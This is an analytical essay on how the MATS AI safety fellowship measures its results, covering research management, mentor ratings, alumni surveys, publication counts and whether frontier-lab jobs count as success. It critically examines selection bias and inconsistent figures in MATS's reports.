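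Grant writing is the only obstacle for which there is some outside evidence. At the start of the winter program, 69% of scholars felt unconfident about submitting a proposal, and at the end 82% felt confident. The summer figures were almost the same, at 70% and 80%. Of the 42 winter scholars who applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for the extension, 30 succeeded. MATS had modelled the research plan on the fund's application form, and one of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop for scholars, so scholars may not do as well with other funders.

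### From Scholar Support to research managers

Scholar Support was opt-in. In Summer 2023, 49 of the 60 scholars booked at least one meeting, but ten scholars used half of the 160 hours. Coaches did not usually meet mentors, and two scholars with the same mentor might see different coaches, which made shared problems hard to spot.

MATS first tried research management with Ethan Perez's scholars during the extension in autumn 2023. The weekly check-ins were compulsory and covered progress, bottlenecks, computing needs and feedback for Perez. He said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own one-to-one check-ins. In the winter cohort, 92% of the 56 scholars who completed the final survey had met a research manager at least once. The change reduced confidentiality somewhat, although managers were to share information only with the scholar's consent.

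Scholars were about equally likely to recommend the two services, at 7.9 out of 10 for each. MATS also asked them how large a grant would have been worth as much to them as all their one-to-one meetings. The average fell from $3,705 for Scholar Support to $1,711 for research management, but the median rose from $750 to $1,000, so which service looks better depends on which measure is used.

One summer scholar answered $40,000 and confirmed that it was not a typing error. Other totals in the report suggest that about 30 people answered these questions. If so, that one answer raised the average by more than $1,200, from about $2,450. Even without that answer, the average would still have fallen, so the outlier explains only part of the drop.

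The change in who used the service probably explains much of the rest. In the summer, the people estimating Scholar Support's value had all chosen to use it, and a few had used it heavily. In the winter, nearly everyone had a research manager, including people who would never have booked a coach. The median is the better guide to what a typical user gained, but the average is more useful for judging whether the total benefit justified the cost.

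The estimates of time saved show a similar pattern. The median scholar reported 8 extra productive hours over eight weeks in the summer and 10 over ten weeks in the winter, or one hour a week in both cases. The mean fell from about 2.8 hours a week to 2.1.

Mentors valued research management at an average of $5,900 and a median of $3,000, more than scholars did. Their net promoter score for it was only +7, partly because the formula gives no credit for a rating of 7 or 8. Yet every mentor who answered wanted a research manager again, and only one wanted a different person.

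### Testing the measures on later cohorts

The 2026 selection analysis lets readers check some of these measures over a longer period. Its mentor rating is the average of scores for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. The table also shows how much a single overall impression accounts for these four scores, and how research plan grades correlate with mentors' ratings.

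| Cohort | Scholars rated | Mean rating | Rated 8 or more | Variation due to one overall factor | Correlation with plan grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% | 62% | – |
| 7.0 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% | 60% | 0.23 |
| 8.0 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% | 66% | 0.11 |
| 9.0 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% | 69% | 0.06 |

MATS concludes that ratings were remarkably stable, with 25–35% of scholars rated 8 or above. In the table, however, the share ranges from 22% to 40%, with the highest figure in the latest cohort, 9.0. The rise from 25% in 8.0 would be some evidence of improvement if the same people had rated both cohorts.

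The average rating depends about as much on how MATS calculates it as on the cohort. MATS's analysis of CodeSignal uses composite ratings computed at the time for cohorts 7.0 and 8.0, with averages between 6.98 and 7.10. For 7.0, that is at least 0.24 below the figure in the table, while the averages for the four cohorts differ by at most 0.36. The table also lists 106 rated scholars for 8.0, although MATS gives the size of that cohort as 98.

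#### One impression or four

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the four scores that captures the most variation between scholars. This average captured 60–69% of the variation, and all four scores had nearly equal weight in it. If the scores were unrelated, it would have captured only a little more than a quarter. A scholar whom a mentor rated highly on one quality usually did well on the others too.

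MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every score. That may be right, but good researchers may actually tend to know more about AI safety and execute projects better. The analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations, and to do so MATS would need to have a different person judge each quality.

A second pattern accounts for another 21–23% of the variation in the four scores, though the write-up's text gives 10–15%. The higher range is almost as much as one score would contribute if it were independent of the other three. The write-up does not identify the pattern. Commitment to the mission has the lowest weight in the overall factor in 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0, so it may be the quality that varies most independently. If so, the average could stay the same while scholars became more skilled and less committed.

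#### Research plans as a check

Research plan grades do little to confirm the mentors' ratings. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, named after two versions of the plan, reports rank correlations between the grades and ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06. With 72 to 98 scholars per cohort, only the first is hard to dismiss as chance, and the apparent decline could also be chance. MATS also introduced a new grading scheme in 9.0.

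The plan grades barely correlated with whether scholars later published (0.08, −0.03 and 0.04). The last figure means little, because scholars in MATS 9.0 had had hardly any time to publish. MATS suggests that graders and mentors may value different things, or that the data are too noisy. It still recommends mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure of how well a scholar did, but its write-up includes no test of whether those ratings predict publications better than the plan grades do.

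If mentors' ratings are unreliable, that may also partly explain the earlier finding that CodeSignal and most application data failed to predict them, since nothing can predict a noisy score well.

#### Different mentors in each cohort

Kidd has argued that MATS scholars are getting better. In the comments on his 2025 post *AI safety undervalues founders*, he said that measures of technical ability, including mentor ratings, had "consistently increased". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the typical scholar had become worse. He said that at the end of a program, half of the scholars could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk.

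The averages for 6.0 to 8.0, the latest cohorts that had finished by then, do not show a consistent increase, though Kidd may have meant only the ratings for technical skill. Habryka suspected that ratings were rising because more mentors now wanted machine-learning skill above all, and he asked for ratings broken down by mentor. Kidd called this explanation basically correct and thought the change was good, while Habryka thought it selected for the wrong people.

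On that account, a mentor's rating measures how well a scholar meets that mentor's needs. Stable averages suggest that mentors remained about as happy with their scholars while MATS took on many more mentors. They cannot show that scholars in 9.0 were as good as those in 6.0, because a change in how strictly mentors rate could hide an improvement or a decline. MATS could make a better comparison by using the ratings that returning mentors gave in each cohort. Seven of the 23 mentors in Winter 2023–24 had taught in an earlier cohort. MATS could also have several mentors grade the same work without knowing which cohort it came from.

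## Counting jobs and publications after the program

MATS expects most of its impact to come from scholars' later careers, which ratings and grades from the program can't measure. A reader commenting on the Summer 2023 retrospective guessed that one to five scholars might account for most of a cohort's impact, and asked which scholars MATS was most excited about. MATS staff found the guess plausible but said it was hard to judge a scholar's impact until 3 to 12 months after the program, so they left careers to a later report. They were also wary of judging scholars by what they finished at MATS, because some mentors tell scholars to switch projects often to develop their taste.

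### The 2024 alumni survey

Of the roughly 157 alumni of MATS's first four cohorts, 72 (46%) answered its 2024 survey. Among these respondents, 49% were working or interning in AI alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS adds these to get 78%, but independent researchers may have no income, so the total isn't an employment rate. The 49% includes both people at nonprofits and people on the safety teams of large AI companies.

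Alumni who answer such a survey may be doing better than those who don't, so the 78% who work on alignment (56 people) may overstate the share among all alumni. If none of the 85 or so who didn't answer worked on alignment, the overall share would be 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it would be 141 out of 157, or 90%. Neither extreme is likely. If they were half as likely as the respondents to work on alignment, the overall share would be about 57%.

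The survey is much less informative about how many alumni work on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful). MATS first published a figure of 7% (five people) and later corrected it to 1.4% (one person). It removed the two people who should not have been in the survey and two who had answered too late for its statistics. Including those two late answers would make the figure 4.1%, which MATS considers misleading because it also left out other late answers. The missing answers matter far more than this correction, because with one capabilities worker among 72 respondents, the share among all 157 alumni could be anywhere from 1% to 55%. People who have left safety work also have less reason to answer.

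Since MATS, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer. Only 8% thought MATS had not helped them in these applications, while 49% thought it had helped by improving their research or technical skills, and 38% by giving them something to show employers.

Sixty-eight percent of respondents had published alignment research during or since the program. The most common type was a post on LessWrong (45%), which needs no peer review, so the 68% can't be compared with a rate of publishing papers.

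Seventy-eight percent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS's summary combines the two answers, but "possibly" is a weak one, since someone who sees a one-in-five chance that their paper depended on MATS could honestly choose it. Ten percent thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Eight percent thought MATS had made its quality much higher.

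Some alumni described larger effects. One wrote that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, would not exist without MATS. If a few people account for most of the program's impact, answers like this one matter more than the percentages, but MATS published only a selection of the answers. Alumni also mentioned drawbacks. One would otherwise have spent more time learning to program, and another came away feeling out of place in AI safety.

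### The Spring 2024 extension

In its follow-up about five months after the extension, MATS found that 11 of the 18 respondents (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work, and three (17%) were doing none. Because the other 18 extension scholars didn't respond, the full-time share among all 36 could be anywhere from 31% to 81%.

Six of the 18 were independent researchers, four were doing PhDs, and one had co-founded Decode Research, an AI safety organisation. Three had no paid position, which MATS called a partial failure of how it prepares scholars to leave. At least one more was working in industry outside AI safety. At least four people therefore had no safety job, but only three were doing no safety work, so "some safety-related work" must include work outside a person's job.

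Most scholars had hoped to join a frontier lab, one of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. MATS found no clear case of a scholar who had planned to do this and succeeded. Several tried and failed, and one got a technical job at a lab but not in safety. Mentors had been more optimistic. Rocket and colleagues reported that mentors thought 41% of the winter scholars could get an offer from an AI safety team within a year. The follow-up doesn't refute this, because the year was not quite over and MATS knew the earlier plans of 16 scholars at most.

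The publication figures for the extension are inconsistent, unless they are based on different definitions. According to the summary, about 75% of scholars published their results in some form, including blog posts and code, and 57% of those had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of the cohort. Further down, 57% is the share of the whole cohort that published a peer-reviewed paper.

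### The 2025 survey and the publication tracker

MATS's write-up of the 2025 survey gives no response rate, so readers can't calculate the same kind of range for the 106 alumni in its analysis.

Its figures on employers are unusable. According to the text, 50–80% or more of respondents worked at an AI safety organisation, but in the table the share is 83–100% for every cohort. Another column shows 50–100% working at a frontier lab. Across all cohorts, about 101 of 106 respondents would be at safety organisations and 86 at frontier labs, so at least 81 would have to work at both. The frontier-lab column most likely contains a coding error or records something other than current employers.

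The answers on publications are more useful, although MATS lowered the rates by counting anyone who skipped the question as unpublished. But successful alumni are more likely to take part, which raises the rates.

MATS also tracks alumni papers, which provides a check on the survey. The next table uses figures from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* and combines each cohort's research phase with its extension. If someone took part more than once, MATS counts them only in their latest cohort.

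| Cohort | Survey respondents | Published, survey | People in tracker | Published, tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | – | – |
| 5.0 | 10 | 100% | 51 | 65% |
| 6.0 | 23 | 74% | 75 | 76% |
| 7.0 | 30 | 73% | 73 | 77% |
| 8.0 | 33 | 36% | 96 | 59% |
| 9.0 | – | – | 87 | 14% |

The tracker has much better coverage than any of the surveys. Its table includes 382 people, and the five cohorts had about 415 places, some of which went to returning scholars. The write-up's figure of 584 entries is probably higher because extension scholars have a separate entry for each phase. The tracker can still miss papers, but it doesn't depend on people responding to a survey.

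All ten survey respondents from 5.0 said they had published, while the tracker shows publications for 65% of that cohort. If the ten were a random sample, the chance that all of them had published would be about 1%. Published scholars were probably more likely to respond, and some respondents may also have counted blog posts. The survey and the tracker agree closely for 6.0 and 7.0.

Scholars in 8.0 and 9.0 had had little time to publish, so their low rates don't show a decline. A fair comparison would use the share of each cohort that had published after the same number of months.

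In every cohort, extension scholars were more likely to have published than scholars who stopped after the research phase. In 6.0, 94% of extension scholars had published, compared with 62% of those who stopped. Extension scholars had more time for their papers, but MATS had also selected them a second time, so the difference doesn't measure the extension's effect.

### MATS's public claims

MATS often states that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety. The figure appears in a fundraising statement by Kidd and in MATS's call for applications for Autumn 2026, which the academic mailing list DMANET (2026) carried in June. MATS's home page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, also gave this figure, but a later version, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, gives 75%.

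| Where | Alumni included | In AI safety | Founders | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising statement | Before 2025 | 80% | 10%, "orgs or teams" | – | – |
| June 2026 call | Before 2025 | 80% | 10%, active startups | 200+ | 12,300+ |
| Earlier home page | No limit stated | 80% | – | 200+ | – |
| Later home page | No limit stated | 75% | – | 220+ | 19,000+ |

Neither version of the home page explains how MATS found out where alumni work, how many it could trace, or what counts as working in AI safety. In 2024, MATS said it was researching every alumnus's job itself, mostly from public information, and would publish the results separately. The 80% figure may come from that work. If so, it could be more reliable than the survey figure of 78%, but readers would need to know how many alumni MATS traced to judge its reliability.

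Limiting the count to alumni from before 2025 affects the share, because they had had about a year or more to find work. The home page does not mention this limit. If MATS now includes recent scholars who are still looking for jobs, the share could fall from 80% to 75% without any older alumni leaving the field.

About 300 people took part before 2025, so 10% would be roughly 30 founders. They may have founded fewer than 30 organisations, since each co-founder of a startup counts separately. The fundraising statement also includes people who founded teams, while the June call includes only startups that are still active. The June definition is narrower but gives the same 10%, which suggests that MATS described one count in two ways.

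The paper totals include every paper that scholars helped write, even those their mentors might have finished without them. The citation total is harder to interpret. It rose by more than half between the June call and the later home page, while the number of papers rose by only about a tenth. Older papers keep collecting citations, but such a fast increase suggests that MATS replaced an outdated figure or changed how it counts.

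Citations also seem to be concentrated in the early cohorts. The averages in the publication tracker add up to about 6,800 citations for scholars in cohorts 5.0 to 9.0, counting a paper twice if two scholars wrote it. If the total of 12,300 uses the same method, the first four cohorts, which have about 157 alumni, account for at least 45% of the citations. Their papers have had the most time to be cited, so this doesn't show that the early scholars were better. But the total provides little information about the cohorts MATS has run since 2024.

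### Outside counts and evaluations

Christopher Clay collected the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS, for *Where do AI safety fellows go?* About 80% of alumni across all nine still worked in AI safety. Clay produced this figure quickly, using AI tools and personal judgement, and describes it as directional only.

The 218 profiles cover about half of MATS's alumni, who numbered 446 in January 2026 according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. People who leave the field may not list the fellowship, so Clay's count could be biased in the same direction as the surveys, and it only loosely supports MATS's 80% figure. Clay also found that 45 of the 218 had done another of these fellowships or a similar one, and each program can count the same person as its own success.

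A 2026 audit, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, covers MATS and 16 other programs. It was apparently written by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety. None of the 17 had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Thomas-Walters considers MATS one of the most transparent, but suspects that its figures partly measure how well it selects people. The 30% of alumni who would have come without a stipend were probably motivated enough to enter the field anyway. Even when a program gets someone a job, the field gains a researcher only if the employer would not have found someone equally good.

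Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to speed up people's careers, not to recruit people who would never have entered the field. In an earlier comment, Kidd suggested comparing MATS with a world in which junior researchers apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answers their emails. If speed is the goal, the share of alumni working in AI safety is a poor measure of success, because someone who would have got the same job a month later counts the same as someone who would have needed three more years. The time from application to first safety job would be a better measure.

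According to Kidd, the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has done several detailed internal studies of MATS's impact but has never published them. Kidd also said that MATS was working on its own updated analysis.

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who just got in with applicants who just missed out. Selection is imprecise, so the two groups should be similar in ability, and a later difference in their careers would mostly be due to the program. Researchers could find many of the outcomes in public profiles without a survey. In MATS 10.0, each stream ranked its own applicants, so MATS could compare the lowest-ranked applicants each stream admitted with the highest-ranked on its waiting list. One cohort would probably provide too few such pairs to detect a moderate effect.

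A reader objected that this comparison would miss the outstanding scholars who may account for most of the impact, because they are never close to the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replied that those scholars are also the most likely to succeed without the program. That is plausible if success means getting a job, but less plausible if it means founding an organisation with people they met at MATS, as happened with Apollo.

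### Whether a frontier-lab job is a success

MATS's 2024 figures count a job on a frontier lab's safety team as work on alignment, but not everyone considers such a job a good outcome. When 23 scholars named the organisations they most wanted at the Winter 2023–24 career fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. In the comments on that cohort's retrospective, Akash argued that the labs need MATS's help less because they are popular employers and can pay for talent, and that most scholars could probably do more good at a government AI safety institute, at the evaluation organisation METR or in a new project. Akash asked whether training people for the labs was the most useful thing MATS could do.

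Kidd answered that the survey was only about who should come to the fair, so it showed little about how many scholars wanted to start an organisation. Many scholars were also working on subjects in which the labs had leading teams. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind and admitted to being biased, defended lab jobs on alignment teams but agreed that jobs on capabilities teams were bad. Nanda argued that whoever builds very advanced AI should have an excellent alignment team, and that some research requires direct access to the newest models. New researchers can also learn more at a lab than by starting an organisation, which is very hard without experience.

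The disagreement is partly about scholars' motives, since labs also offer money and status. Kidd conceded that money and status might attract some scholars, but pointed out that mentors' ratings of scholars' motivation had a median of 8. Mentors rated 85% of scholars 6 or higher. A 5 meant that the scholar was partly motivated but might switch to something else if the work became too inconvenient.

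Another reader objected that many of these mentors worked at frontier labs or closely with them, and that having made the same career choice, they were badly placed to judge whether it was a warning sign. MATS replied that lab mentors had given lower ratings. They rated 78% of their scholars at least a 6, compared with 90% for other mentors. Of the scholars rated 5 or lower, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of those rated higher.

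These figures make it unlikely that lab mentors were being generous. But the reader who objected thought the figures reflected less committed scholars rather than stricter marking, which is close to the original worry. A rating during the program also can't show how someone will act after several years at a lab. Kidd shared the concern that people's values might change there, and planned a workshop on safety culture at the labs.

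Job data could settle part of the argument if MATS separated safety roles at frontier labs from other roles there. The closest figure is Clay's estimate, given in a comment, that 4.5% of fellows, or about 30 people, work at frontier labs outside the safety teams. But this estimate covers all nine fellowships and has the same gaps as the rest of the LinkedIn data.
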